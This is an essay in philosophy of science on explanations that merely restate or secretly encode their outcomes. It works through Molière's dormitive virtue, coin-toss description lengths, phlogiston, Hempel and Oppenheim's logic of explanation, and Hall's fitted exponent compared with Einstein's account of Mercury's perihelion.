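# Explanations that predict an outcome without containing it

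## What it means for an explanation to contain its outcome

An explanation accounts for something by pointing to other things. Since at least the seventeenth century, philosophers have complained about explanations that only restate the fact they are supposed to explain. Such an explanation fits what happened perfectly but would not have helped anyone predict it. The same fault occurs in statistics, where a formula with enough adjustable parameters can reproduce any data, and in machine learning, where an apparent explanation of a program's decision can indirectly encode the decision itself.

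The standard example comes from Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Near the end, the players act out a medical degree examination in mock Latin. A doctor asks the candidate why opium makes people sleep. The candidate replies that opium has a "dormitive virtue", a sleep-inducing power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The chorus finds him worthy to join the profession. Another doctor asks why physicians prescribe rhubarb and senna to purge bile, and the candidate answers that both have a purgative power.

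The rhubarb answer shows that a candidate who knew nothing about any drug except its effect could pass this examination. In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor states the general form of such explanations (a thing reliably does something because it has a virtue of doing it) and sorts the complaints against them. Many of them amount to a dilemma. If having a dormitive virtue just means reliably causing sleep, the explanation is circular, or as Joseph Glanvill put it in 1665 about a similar account of fire, "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is some further thing inside the opium, nobody has said what it is, and the only evidence for it is the sleep. Other critics object that the candidate gives no hint of how opium acts on the body.

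Taylor also partly defends the candidate's answer, because it points to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. The phrase also works better as an answer to a different question. If Laura falls asleep sooner than Sarah, it is fair to explain this by saying that Laura took something with a dormitive virtue and Sarah did not. The phrase repeats the fact that opium reliably brings sleep, but it helps explain why Laura fell asleep first. So we need to specify which outcome an explanation is for before we can tell whether it contains that outcome.

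There is some psychological evidence behind the joke. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, gave 160 adults short stories about odd behavior. In one, a man called Randy carries off an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker told him to without meaning it. Half the participants read that people like Randy tend to behave this way. The other half read the same explanation with a name attached, "Depathapy", which the researchers had made up. People found the named version more satisfying. A later experiment suggests that this is because a name leads people to infer an underlying cause. That inference is often sensible, since doctors tend to name conditions that have causes, but "Depathapy" didn't tell participants what the cause was.

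### The requirement

The *outcome* is the fact or data to be explained (philosophers call it the explanandum). The *hypothesis* is the set of statements offered as the explanation (the explanans). The *reader* is whatever derives a prediction from the hypothesis, such as a person, a formula or a trained model.

The hypothesis should therefore let a reader with ordinary background knowledge predict the outcome, and it should do so without relying on a copy of the outcome. The candidate's answer easily meets the first condition, since anyone who hears that opium has a dormitive virtue will predict that opium brings sleep. But that prediction depends on the word "dormitive", which is a Latinate word for "sleep-inducing". Without it, the answer gives the reader no way to predict that opium brings sleep, how much opium it takes, or whether some other plant would do the same.

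### Forty tosses of a coin

If someone tosses a coin forty times and gets heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on to the end, one hypothesis about the results is a *lookup table*, which lists them one by one. Another is the sentence "alternate, starting with heads". Both match all forty results, so accuracy on the known results gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Their sizes differ greatly. A *bit* is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, and a hypothesis's *description length* is the number of bits needed to write it in a fixed language. The lookup table takes one bit per toss, or 40 bits, which is enough to pick one sequence out of 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The length of the sentence depends on the language. If writer and reader have agreed on a codebook of sixteen simple patterns (all heads, all tails, alternating from heads,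 and so on), naming one of them takes four bits. They must agree on the codebook before the tosses, because somebody who had already seen the results could give this sequence a one-bit name, and the codebook would then contain the rest of the information.

The other quantity is *surprise*. If a reader gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is log₂(1/p) bits. With no hypothesis, a reader who assumes a fair coin gives each toss's result a probability of one half, so the surprise is one bit per toss and 40 bits for the whole run.

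| What the reader has | Description length | Surprise at the forty results | Total | Surprise if toss 41 is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (assumes a fair coin) | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Lookup table | 40 | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| "Alternate, starting with heads" | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The lookup table saves nothing, because it removes 40 bits of surprise but takes 40 bits to write down. It has no entry for the forty-first toss, so its reader has to guess. The rule removes the same surprise but takes only 4 bits to write down, and it also predicts heads for a toss that nobody has made yet.

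That prediction is risky because the rule gives tails a probability of zero, so a tail on the forty-first toss would be infinitely surprising. A more careful version would allow for one exception in a hundred. Its total surprise over the forty known results would be about 0.6 bits, and a tail on the next toss would add 6.6 bits, compared with one bit for a reader with no hypothesis.

The amount of data also matters, because a short outcome takes few bits to copy. After only four tosses, the table would take four bits, the same as the rule, so we could not choose between them by size.

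### Where an outcome can hide

The outcome is part of the content of the hypothesis in both the lookup table and the dormitive virtue, so a critic who reads closely enough can find it.

The outcome can also be encoded in the form of the hypothesis or in the choice of hypothesis. A friend who has seen the forty-first toss might hand the reader a card with a remark about the weather. If the two have agreed that blue ink means heads, the reader will predict the toss correctly, and studying the remark won't show how. The friend could also signal the result by choosing between a card about rain and a card about wind. Neither card mentions coins, but the choice depends on the toss. The two don't need an agreement if the game goes on long enough, because a reader who sees many cards and results will learn which go together.

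The reader may also already know the outcome. Someone who watched the tosses will "predict" them correctly from any hypothesis, or even from a blank card. This is hard to rule out because the requirement must allow the reader ordinary background knowledge, since a reader who does not know what a coin is cannot use the rule. It must exclude only knowledge of these particular tosses, but when a reader knows a great deal, it can be hard to say where general knowledge ends and knowledge of the tosses begins.

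*Leakage* occurs when information about the outcome reaches the reader by a route other than the stated content of the hypothesis, as it does with the inked card and with the reader who watched.

### Three kinds of rule

Philosophers and scientists have tried to keep explanations from containing their outcomes by restricting the explanations' content, the data used to form them, and their size.

A rule on content forbids the hypothesis to state the outcome, openly or in disguise. The most ambitious version is a ban on self-explanation written in formal logic. Such a rule is meant to exclude the dormitive virtue, but it doesn't exclude the blue ink, because the card's content doesn't state the outcome.

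Rules about data concern the history of a hypothesis instead of its wording. Under these rules, a hypothesis gets credit only for outcomes that its maker did not use to build it, a property philosophers call use-novelty. The worry behind the rules is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, the philosopher Karl Popper objected to explanations in what he called pseudosciences because their defenders could always adjust them afterwards to fit whatever happened. Popper thought that a genuine scientific theory risked being wrong.

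A size rule limits an explanation's description length so that a copy of the outcome will not fit. This is appealing because nobody has to decide what counts as a disguised copy. *How do low level hypotheses constrain high level ones?*, a post on an online forum, describes a game based on this idea, in which two friends, Alice and Bob, look for the smallest explanation that fits the facts. "A witch caused Henry to fall ill" loses because "Henry fell ill" is shorter and covers the same facts. But when Sally has touched Henry and Bob, and all three are now sick, "Sally is contagious" beats a list of who is ill.

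The post then shows the game going wrong. A diamond has vanished from a museum, and Bob offers one hypothesis for each of the four diamond thieves he knows of in the city. Alice proposes that the diamond spontaneously ceased to exist, which is shorter because it does not have to name a thief. Bob replies that objects do not do that, and adds every physics experiment ever done to the facts they must explain. Alice then proposes that the standard model of physics always holds, except that the diamond ceased to exist. Bob's best reply, the standard model plus thief number three, is still longer. The post attributes the problem to the players' limits, because they cannot work out from the laws of physics which thief did it, and so those laws do not shorten the story about thieves.

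Put more simply, Alice wins because "the diamond ceased to exist" nearly restates the outcome, "the diamond is gone". As with the four-toss coin, an outcome this small takes fewer words to repeat than to explain. A limit on a hypothesis's size is effective when the hypothesis has to cover a lot of data, but here it has to cover only one missing diamond.

### Phlogiston

Molière's candidate is fictional, but real chemists believed in phlogiston, and whether their theory contained its outcomes is disputed. For most of the eighteenth century, chemists held that phlogiston was the substance responsible for burning. According to the theory, burning wood gave off phlogiston as flame and left ash, and a heated metal gave it off and left a *calx*, the powder that chemists now call an oxide. A flame in a closed vessel went out because the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold.

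Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, uses the phlogiston theory as a model of fake explanation in the essay *Fake Causality*. He objects that chemists said the air in the vessel must have become saturated only after they saw the flame go out, and had not predicted that it would. Used this way, the theory could explain any result, so nobody could say what it ruled out.

Yudkowsky describes the mistake as bad bookkeeping and illustrates it with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A soldier in a line sees one neighbor in front and one behind, so he counts three, including himself. He asks the man behind him how many he can see, hears "three", and concludes that there are six, having counted some soldiers twice. Similarly, the heat of a fire may count as evidence for phlogiston, but a chemist who has used that evidence to form the hypothesis cannot count it again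 as a successful prediction.

The chemist Antoine Lavoisier had made much the same charge at the time. In *Reflections on Phlogiston*, published in 1786, he called phlogiston a "veritable Proteus", after the sea god who changes shape. He pointed out that its defenders gave it weight in some reactions and none in others, and said it passed through glass only when they needed that to explain an experiment. They also said it made substances caustic, yet metals, which were supposedly full of it, mostly had no taste, while their calces, which had supposedly lost it, were corrosive. The defenders' explanation was that a calx was corrosive because it tended to recombine with phlogiston.

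But the same essay contains evidence for the other side. Georg Stahl, the theory's founder, held that phlogiston was heavy, so a metal should get lighter as it turns to calx. His version therefore ruled out a gain in weight, and it was wrong, because the metal gets heavier. Lavoisier also credited Stahl with discovering that metals turn to calx by a kind of burning, and that the power to burn can pass from one body to another, as when charcoal turns a calx back into metal. He considered both discoveries lasting, but remarked that Stahl would have earned no glory by saying only that things burn because they contain an inflammable principle. That statement alone is the same kind of explanation as the dormitive virtue. The claim about transfer connects one reaction with another, and the philosopher James Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that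 the theory did get part of the world's causal structure right.

Historians go further in defending phlogiston. Hasok Chang, in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010), points out that disagreements among phlogiston chemists are no argument against any one chemist's position. This answers much of the Proteus charge, but not the part about corrosive calces, if Lavoisier reported that maneuver fairly. Chang also discusses a case from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. On Musgrave's account, Joseph Priestley predicted in 1783 that a calx would turn back into metal when heated in "inflammable air" (hydrogen), which he took to be phlogiston itself, and it did.

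Priestley's own report, *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), is less tidy. He put minium, a calx of lead, under a glass receiver full of inflammable air and heated it with a burning lens. The minium blackened and turned into liquid lead as the volume of air shrank. Earlier trials had given him a hint, because the lead in hot glass seemed to absorb the gas. But he wrote that he had "no fixed opinion on the subject", and thought it more likely that some other kind of air would be left over. In a more careful run, 101 measures of gas shrank to two, and he concluded that inflammable air was nothing but phlogiston. This was only loosely a prediction. Still, if inflammable air is phlogiston, and a metal is its calx plus phlogiston, then anyone could have worked out before the experiment that lead should appear and the gas should disappear.

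This kind of success did not make the theory true. Lavoisier reinterpreted the experiment as oxygen leaving the calx and joining the hydrogen to make water. Priestley had not noticed the new water because he had worked over water. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found it.

Priestley then heated minium in other gases. Most of them produced no metal, including nitrous air, which he was sure contained phlogiston. He decided that nitrous air must hold its phlogiston "too obstinately" to give it up to the minium. This explanation only restated the result he had just seen, which is the habit Yudkowsky describes of starting with the result and fitting the theory to it afterwards. A few pages earlier, Priestley's hypothesis had given readers a way to predict the result of the lead experiment, which could have gone against him.

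## Snow on Mount Everest and the attempt to ban self-explanation by logic

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim required every scientific explanation to allow a prediction, as Priestley's hypothesis about lead did. They held that an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it early enough could have used it to predict the outcome, and that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in whether we already know that the outcome occurred. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Carl Hempel*, Hempel's approach dominated the philosophy of science during his two decades at Princeton.

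One of their examples is a mercury thermometer that someone plunges into hot water. The mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass, and the column rises. The explanation combines general laws about how mercury and glass respond to heat with particular facts about this thermometer and this water. Someone who knew all of that, but had never watched a thermometer, could have predicted the drop.

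Hempel and Oppenheim then tried to state the pattern exactly, in a simple formal language. T is a general theory, C describes particular conditions, and E describes the outcome, which has to be a particular fact. T and C must both be true, and they explain E only if

- T and C together entail E, and
- C alone does not entail E.

The second clause bans complete self-explanation. Without it, the law of gravitation and the statement "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" would together explain why Mary is blonde. The clause also excludes the lookup table of coin tosses, because a list of forty results entails those results without any law.

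### How a law about metals explains snow

These two clauses are too weak, as Hempel and Oppenheim showed with a counterexample of their own. It uses four statements:

- **T:** All metals are good conductors of heat.
- **I**, an instance of T: If the Eiffel Tower is metal, it is a good conductor of heat.
- **E:** Mount Everest is snowcapped.
- **C:** If I is true, then Mount Everest is snowcapped.

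In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Everest is snowcapped, so C is true whatever the Eiffel Tower is like. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. T covers all metals, so it entails I.
2. C says that if I is true, Everest is snowcapped.
3. Therefore Everest is snowcapped.

C alone does not entail E. If the Eiffel Tower were metal and conducted heat badly, the statement I would be false, so C would be true even if Everest had no snow. T and C therefore satisfy both clauses, and a law about metals "explains" the snow. The same method lets any true law "explain" any true particular fact.

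The trouble comes from C, which can be established by observation in only two ways. One is to look at Everest and find snow. The other is to show that I is false, by finding that the Eiffel Tower is metal and conducts heat badly, but that would refute T. Anyone who accepts T can therefore learn that C is true only by learning that E is true, so nobody could use T and C to predict the snow. In such a case, as the philosopher Wesley Salmon puts it in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, we are simply using E to explain E.

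To exclude this, Hempel and Oppenheim required that someone who accepts T be able to verify C without thereby verifying E. More exactly, some set of basic sentences must be consistent with T and entail C but not E. A *basic sentence* affirms or denies that particular things have some property or stand in some relation. The snow example fails because any basic sentences that entail C but not E contradict T. An ordinary explanation passes, such as that a spoon conducts heat well because it is metal and all metals do. An investigator can find out that the spoon is metal without testing how it conducts heat.

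### Quine's imperfection and Hempel's sex

The repaired definition lasted thirteen years. Then Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961), in *Hempel and Oppenheim on Explanation*, proved that it still let almost any theory explain almost any particular fact. Salmon gives a worked instance, which involves Hempel himself and the logician W. V. Quine:

- **T:** Either everyone is imperfect, or every philosopher is male.
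- **C:** If Quine is imperfect or Hempel is not a philosopher, then Hempel is male.
- **E:** Hempel is male.

Salmon assumes that everyone is imperfect, which makes T true. C is true because Hempel was male. T and C together imply E, that Hempel is male, whether or not Quine is imperfect. If Quine is imperfect, C implies that Hempel is male. If Quine is perfect, then not everyone is imperfect, so by T every philosopher is male. Hempel is then male if he is a philosopher, and if he isn't, C implies that he is male.

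This time the added condition doesn't help. An investigator could in principle verify C without learning Hempel's sex, by finding that Quine is perfect and that Hempel is a philosopher. These findings are consistent with T, and they would make the "if" part of C false, which makes C true. Salmon remarks that one could use the same method to deduce a theory from the economic law that each extra dollar matters less to a person than the last, and then use that theory to explain the Challenger space shuttle explosion.

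Kaplan (1961), in *Explanation Revisited*, pointed out the loophole that Hempel and Oppenheim had required only that the verifying facts be possible. If everyone is imperfect, nobody will ever find that Quine is perfect, so nobody can actually verify C this way.

The same loophole admits much simpler cases. A diamond conducts heat well, though it is not a metal. Let C be the statement that this diamond either is a metal or conducts heat well. C is true, and together with the law that all metals conduct heat well, it entails that the diamond conducts heat well. C also meets the added condition, because if the diamond were a metal, an investigator could verify C by finding that it is one. Kaplan proved that whenever some false conditions would have explained a true outcome, the definition accepts in their place the true statement "either those conditions hold or the outcome does".

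Kaplan's repair requires C to consist only of true basic sentences joined by "and". This excludes "The diamond is a metal", which is a basic sentence but false. It also excludes "The diamond is a metal or conducts heat well", which is true but not a basic sentence. The conditional statements about Everest and Hempel are excluded because they are not basic sentences either.

Kaplan also wanted explanation to meet two demands. If a theory explains a fact, any stronger theory that entails the first one should explain it too, and whatever follows logically from explained facts should count as explained. Hempel and Oppenheim's definition met neither demand. Kaplan met both by first defining which simple statements a theory explains directly, and then counting all their logical consequences as explained. He admitted that the second demand has an odd result. The law about metals explains why a metal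 spoon conducts heat well, so it must also explain why the spoon is *either metal or a good conductor*. But the obvious explanation of this either/or statement starts from the fact that the spoon is metal, and that fact entails the statement without any law.

Jaegwon Kim proposed a different repair in 1963. One of his conditions was that if we rewrite C as a series of "either/or" clauses joined by "and", E must not entail any of them. In Salmon's example, one of the clauses is "either Quine is perfect or Hempel is male". "Hempel is male" entails that clause, so Kim's condition rules out the explanation. But Morgan, in *Kim on Deductive Explanation* (1970), proved that Hempel and Oppenheim's definition can be trivialized in a very similar way even with Kim's conditions added.

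Salmon regards these failures as technical defects that call for technical tinkering, and traces them to one rule of ordinary logic. The rule lets us infer "p or q" from any true statement p, whatever q is. So anyone who knows the outcome can infer a longer statement that doesn't openly assert it, and offer that statement as a condition. Kaplan's repair excludes all such statements from C.

Even a definition without this defect would depend on the choice of vocabulary. Hempel and Oppenheim required that we replace every defined term with its definition before applying their test. If "dormitive" just means "sleep-inducing", then "opium has a dormitive virtue" becomes a statement of the outcome and fails the test. But if we leave "has a dormitive virtue" undefined, then "whatever has a dormitive virtue brings sleep" can serve as T, and the candidate's answer passes both their test and Kaplan's.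 We cannot tell from the logic whether the property is real or only another name for the effect.

### Why a complete ban is impossible

It may seem that the remedy is a stricter rule, under which C and E may not share any content at all. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this and proved that it would exclude nearly every explanation we want to keep. The spoon shows why. "The spoon is metal" is logically equivalent to two statements taken together:

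- (a) The spoon is metal or conducts heat well.
- (b) The spoon is metal or does not conduct heat well.

"The spoon conducts heat well" is also equivalent to a pair:

- (a) The spoon is metal or conducts heat well.
- (c) The spoon is not metal or conducts heat well.

Statement (a) appears in both pairs, so the condition and the outcome share it. Statement (c) is the law about metals applied to the spoon, so it follows from T alone. The condition that the spoon is metal is therefore needed only to supply (a), which it already contains.

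According to their theorem, every explanation of a particular fact divides in this way into a part that the theory entails by itself and a part that explains itself. Under a complete ban, the law could explain only statements like (c), not why this spoon conducts heat well. Hempel and Oppenheim also declined to allow overlap up to some limit, because they could find no principled place to set it. Kaplan's step-by-step definition was partly an attempt to set such a limit.

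They answered the complaint that this makes all explanation circular. The premises of a valid deduction do contain the conclusion, but general laws cover far more than the one outcome being explained. The law about metals applies to every metal spoon and bridge, just as "alternate, starting with heads" applies to a toss that nobody has made yet.

But extra content is not enough, as one of Hempel and Oppenheim's footnotes shows. Suppose someone combines Kepler's laws of planetary motion with Boyle's law about the pressure and volume of gases. The combination has more content than Kepler's laws and entails them, but unlike Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, it doesn't explain them. It is in effect a lookup table with an unrelated entry added, and it satisfies any rule that requires only extra content. Hempel and Oppenheim could not state in general terms how the two cases differ, so they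 restricted their definition to explanations of particular events.

Philip Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification* (1981) addresses this by judging explanations together instead of one at a time. It treats explanation as the unification of many facts. Its basic unit is the *argument pattern*, a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. Science explains well when it derives many conclusions from few patterns. Boyle's law doesn't help unify the facts about planets, so adding it to Kepler's laws gains nothing.

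Taken alone, though, this standard would rank absurd patterns highest. "God wills that P; whatever God wills comes about; so P" is one pattern, and it yields every fact. "P, so P" is shorter still. Kitcher therefore requires patterns to be *stringent*, meaning that they restrict which arguments can fit them. A Newtonian pattern requires masses, forces and an equation of motion, so most sentences cannot go into its blanks, whereas any sentence fits the pattern about God. A defender of that pattern could write instructions that allow only certain sentences in the blank, but Kitcher counts the unification as spurious if changing the instructions would let the same pattern yield any sentence whatever.

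The template about God is very short, but it predicts nothing until somebody fills in P, and they must already know the outcome to fill it in correctly. Limiting the size of a hypothesis is therefore not enough if the limit counts only the template and ignores what goes into the blank, because it would favor explanations with the least content.

Some philosophers think certain self-explanations are legitimate. *Self-Explanation and Empty-Base Explanation*, by Kappes, separates the reasons in an explanation (its base) from the principle that connects them to the outcome (its link). For the spoon, the base is that it is metal, and the link is the law that all metals conduct heat well. Kappes accepts that nothing can be a reason for itself, since "P because P" is never right. But in a broader sense of "explains", the link also helps to explain the outcome. Kappes argues that there is no good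 reason to extend this ban to links.

The distinction helps with a puzzle about laws of nature. On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a law is only a true generalization, made true by its instances. The fact that the spoon conducts heat well then helps explain why the law holds, and the law helps explain that same fact. Kappes replies that the law is the link here, not one of the reasons, so nothing is a reason for itself. Kappes also argues that some explanations have no base. For example, it may be in the nature of "or" and "not" that either the sun is shining or it isn't.

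A Humean law can still support a real prediction. A person can learn how metals behave from pans and wires, and then predict how the spoon will behave before anyone tests it. The spoon's behavior is one of the facts that make the law true, but the person need not have learned the law from it. Explanations without a base are less useful for predicting observations, because Kappes's examples mostly concern truths of logic, natures and God's existence.

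### Syphilis and a flagpole

All of this assumes that explanation and prediction go together. Hempel later split that thesis in two in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*. He defended the claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the first half with a medical example. Paresis is a late form of syphilis that only people with untreated syphilis get. We explain a patient's paresis by saying that he had untreated syphilis. But as Salmon notes in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, only about a quarter of people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the right prediction for any one of them is that he won't.

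Hempel replied that syphilis alone does not explain the paresis. He pointed out that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but buying a ticket does not explain why a man won.

The two cases look less alike if we measure surprise. Paresis has a probability of one quarter in a patient with untreated syphilis, so it carries two bits of surprise. If one person in ten thousand had paresis, a doctor who knew nothing about the patient would face about 13 bits, and the diagnosis of syphilis would remove 11 of them. A win for someone holding one ticket in a sweepstakes with a million entries still carries about 20 bits. Hempel wanted an explanation to make its outcome at least reasonably probable. Syphilis fails that test, but it makes paresis far less surprising, which is a good reason to call it at least part of an explanation. If so, a hypothesis should improve a reader's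 prediction, but it need not make the outcome likely. Salmon also thinks the example counts against the thesis once the thesis covers statistical explanations. The first half of the thesis holds where T and C strictly entail E, because it then means only that the conclusion follows from the premises.

Hempel illustrated his second reply with skin cancer. Strong ultraviolet radiation often causes no cancer, but perhaps some people are "radiation-sensitive", or disposed to develop cancer when exposed. If a sensitive patient was exposed, cancer was to be expected. But the doctor learns of the sensitivity only from the cancer. Hempel called such explanations *self-evidencing*, because the outcome is an indispensable part of the evidence for them. He denied that this makes them circular, since the outcome supports a premise but is not itself a premise.

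Hempel's other example of a self-evidencing explanation is more convincing. Astronomers explain dark lines in a star's spectrum by saying that its atmosphere contains elements such as hydrogen and calcium, and the lines may be their only evidence that the elements are there. But a general theory of how atoms absorb light connects the elements with those lines. There is no such theory for "radiation-sensitive." Until someone finds a separate test for it, which Hempel thought conceivable, a doctor learns little more from the term than Molière's examiners learned from "dormitive."

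The second half of the thesis faces more counterexamples. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but does not explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Hempel himself mentions Koplik spots, small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles and predict the fever without explaining it. He did not think this example settled the matter, because injecting a little virus into the cheek might produce the spots without the disease, in which case no strict law would connect them. Salmon also discusses a sample of table salt that dissolves in water after a man has cast a spell on it. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so the law is true and the prediction is correct, but the spell does not help the salt dissolve.

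The best-known counterexample, from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is a flagpole. A vertical pole 10 meters high stands on flat ground with the sun 30 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is the height of the pole divided by the tangent of the sun's angle, or about 17.3 meters. The height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But the same equation also lets anyone who measures the shadow and the sun's angle deduce that the pole is 10 meters high. The deduction is valid, the law is true and the prediction is exact, yet few people would say that the pole is 10 meters high because its shadow is 17.3 meters long. Salmon argues that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way around.

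Philosophers disagree about whether Kitcher's theory can handle such cases. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* argues that it cannot, and that much the same objection defeats both it and Hempel's theory. Baron and Norton (2021), in *Metaphysical Explanation*, are more optimistic. They model an account of explanation in metaphysics on Kitcher's, and argue that it ensures that explanation runs in only one direction and that nothing explains itself.

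The shadow also passes the test that blocked the snow on Everest. A surveyor can measure it without measuring the pole, and its length alone does not entail the pole's height. But the pole causes the shadow to have that length, so a reader who predicts the height from the shadow is relying on information that came from the outcome. Hempel and Oppenheim's rules could not exclude this because they cover what statements entail and how someone could verify them, but not what caused the facts that the statements report.

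## Mercury's orbit, explained by a fitted exponent and by general relativity

Rules about logic cannot exclude cases like the flagpole, so many philosophers of science look instead at how a hypothesis was made, especially whether its maker built it from the data it is meant to explain. They often discuss the orbit of Mercury, because two very different hypotheses gave the same correct figure for it. An astronomer reached one by adjusting an exponent until it fitted, while the other, general relativity, had no number to adjust.

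Mercury moves around the sun in an ellipse, and the point of the ellipse nearest the sun is its *perihelion*. The pull of the other planets slowly turns the ellipse, which moves the perihelion around the sun. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the perihelion should advance about 530 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it advances slightly faster. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb later put the excess at 43 arcseconds per century. At that rate, the excess alone would take about three million years to carry the perihelion once around the sun.

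In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), Asaph Hall reviewed the explanations astronomers had tried. An unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit could supply the missing pull, and observers reported such planets in 1859 and 1878. But nobody could confirm them, and they would also have disturbed the known planets. A flattened sun would also have the right effect, but measurements showed the sun was almost exactly a sphere. A theory borrowed from electrodynamics accounted for only a small part of the motion. Hall concluded that no explanation remained.

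The astronomer Ernest Brown described the general difficulty in *Celestial Mechanics* (1896), a review of Newcomb's work. Inventing a cause for one stray motion is easy, but the solar system has so many bodies that the same cause will usually affect another of them much more than observations allow.

### Hall's exponent

Newton's law makes the sun's pull fall off as 1/r², where r is the distance from the sun. Hall replaced the exponent 2 with 2 + d and asked what value of d would move Mercury's perihelion by the right amount. He used a formula that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published in 1873. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle that a planet sweeps out between its nearest and farthest points is about 180° / √(1 − d). The rest is short:

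1. If d is zero, the angle is 180°. The farthest point lies directly opposite the nearest one, and the perihelion stays where it is.
2. If d is very small, 1/√(1 − d) is almost exactly 1 + d/2, so the angle is 180° × (1 + d/2).
3. A full orbit goes out and back, so the planet returns to its perihelion after 360° + 180° × d.

The perihelion therefore advances by 180° × d in each orbit, or 648,000 × d arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds per century is 0.1036 arcseconds per orbit. Dividing by 648,000 gives d = 0.00000016, which matches Hall's exponent of 2.00000016.

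In this calculation d is only the observed advance in different units, so as an explanation of Mercury's motion alone, the law just returns the measurement used to set d. If Newcomb had measured 60 arcseconds, Hall would have found d = 0.00000022, and the fit would have been just as good.

But Hall's law applies to every orbit, and the advance of πd does not depend on the orbit's size or on what the body orbits. Once d is fitted to Mercury's orbit, the law predicts the same advance per orbit for Venus, the earth, Mars and the moon. Hall recognized that these predictions could fail, and wrote that any flaw in Newton's law would probably show first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the moon.

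According to Brown's review, Newcomb thought this was the only explanation at all probable, and he used it in the official American tables of the planets. With d set at 0.0000001612, it added 43.37 arcseconds per century to the motion of Mercury's perihelion, 16.98 to Venus's, 10.45 to Earth's and 5.55 to Mars's. These figures differ only because the planets complete different numbers of orbits in a century.

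The moon completes about 1,337 orbits of the earth in a century, so Hall's law adds about 140 arcseconds to the motion of its perigee (the point of its orbit nearest the earth), or 1.4 per year. This would remove nearly all of the 1.56 arcseconds per year by which the best available theory of the moon, Peter Hansen's, differed from observation. But Hansen's theory was off by twice as much for the moon's node, the point where its orbit crosses the plane of the earth's orbit, and Hall's law has no effect on nodes. Either some other cause was at work or Hansen had miscalculated. Brown wrote that the question had to wait for a more exact theory of the moon.

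Brown then developed that theory himself. By 1903 his figures for the perigee, calculated with Newton's exponent of exactly 2, agreed with observation so closely that they ruled out Hall's law, which would have added another 1.4 arcseconds per year.

### Einstein's formula

Albert Einstein presented his explanation to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on November 18, 1915. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper, which derives an equation for the shape of an orbit from the general theory of relativity. With x standing for 1/r and φ for the angle around the sun, the equation is

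(dx/dφ)² = 2A/B² + (α/B²)x − x² + αx³

The constants A and B describe the particular orbit. The first three terms on the right are Newton's, and on their own they give an ellipse that doesn't rotate. The last term, αx³, makes the ellipse rotate. Its coefficient α equals 2GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun and c the speed of light. For the sun, α is about 3 kilometers.

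The same α also appears in the second term, which represents the ordinary pull of the sun. Nobody could adjust α to improve the fit for Mercury's perihelion without spoiling the fit for the length of Mercury's year. Einstein's equation therefore leaves nothing free, and the advance in each orbit is

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how far it departs from a circle. The quantity 6πGM/c² is about 27.8 kilometers, and for Mercury a(1 − e²) is about 55.5 million kilometers. Dividing one by the other gives 0.000000502 radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Over 415 orbits that comes to 43 arcseconds. Einstein compared this with the astronomers' figure of 45, give or take 5.

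The two laws agree about Mercury and almost nowhere else:

| Body | Orbits per century | Advance per century under Hall's law (arcseconds) | Advance per century under general relativity (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Venus | 163 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 100 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 53 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Moon | 1,337 | 140 | about 2 |

Einstein's advance shrinks as orbits get larger, and for a body circling the earth it depends on the earth's small mass. The moon's figure of 2 comes mostly from a separate effect of the sun's gravity.

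Observations of the planets could not settle the choice between the two laws in 1915. The perihelion of a nearly circular orbit is hard to locate, so astronomers measure the advance multiplied by the orbit's eccentricity, e. For Mars, Einstein's paper gives this product as 0.75, with an uncertainty of 0.35. Hall's law predicts about 0.52 and Einstein's formula about 0.13, so the Mars measurement slightly favored Hall's law. Einstein thought that only Mercury's advance had been clearly established, and left the judgment to astronomers. Hall's law would have been respectable if not for the evidence from the moon.

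### Whether fitted data can support a hypothesis

Both laws entail the 43 arcseconds, and astronomers knew the figure before either law existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers once counted a fact as a prediction only if no one had verified it when the theory was constructed, and otherwise called it an *accommodation*. By that definition, Einstein gets no more credit for Mercury than Hall does. Most physicists would disagree, because they regard Mercury's orbit as some of the best early evidence for general relativity.

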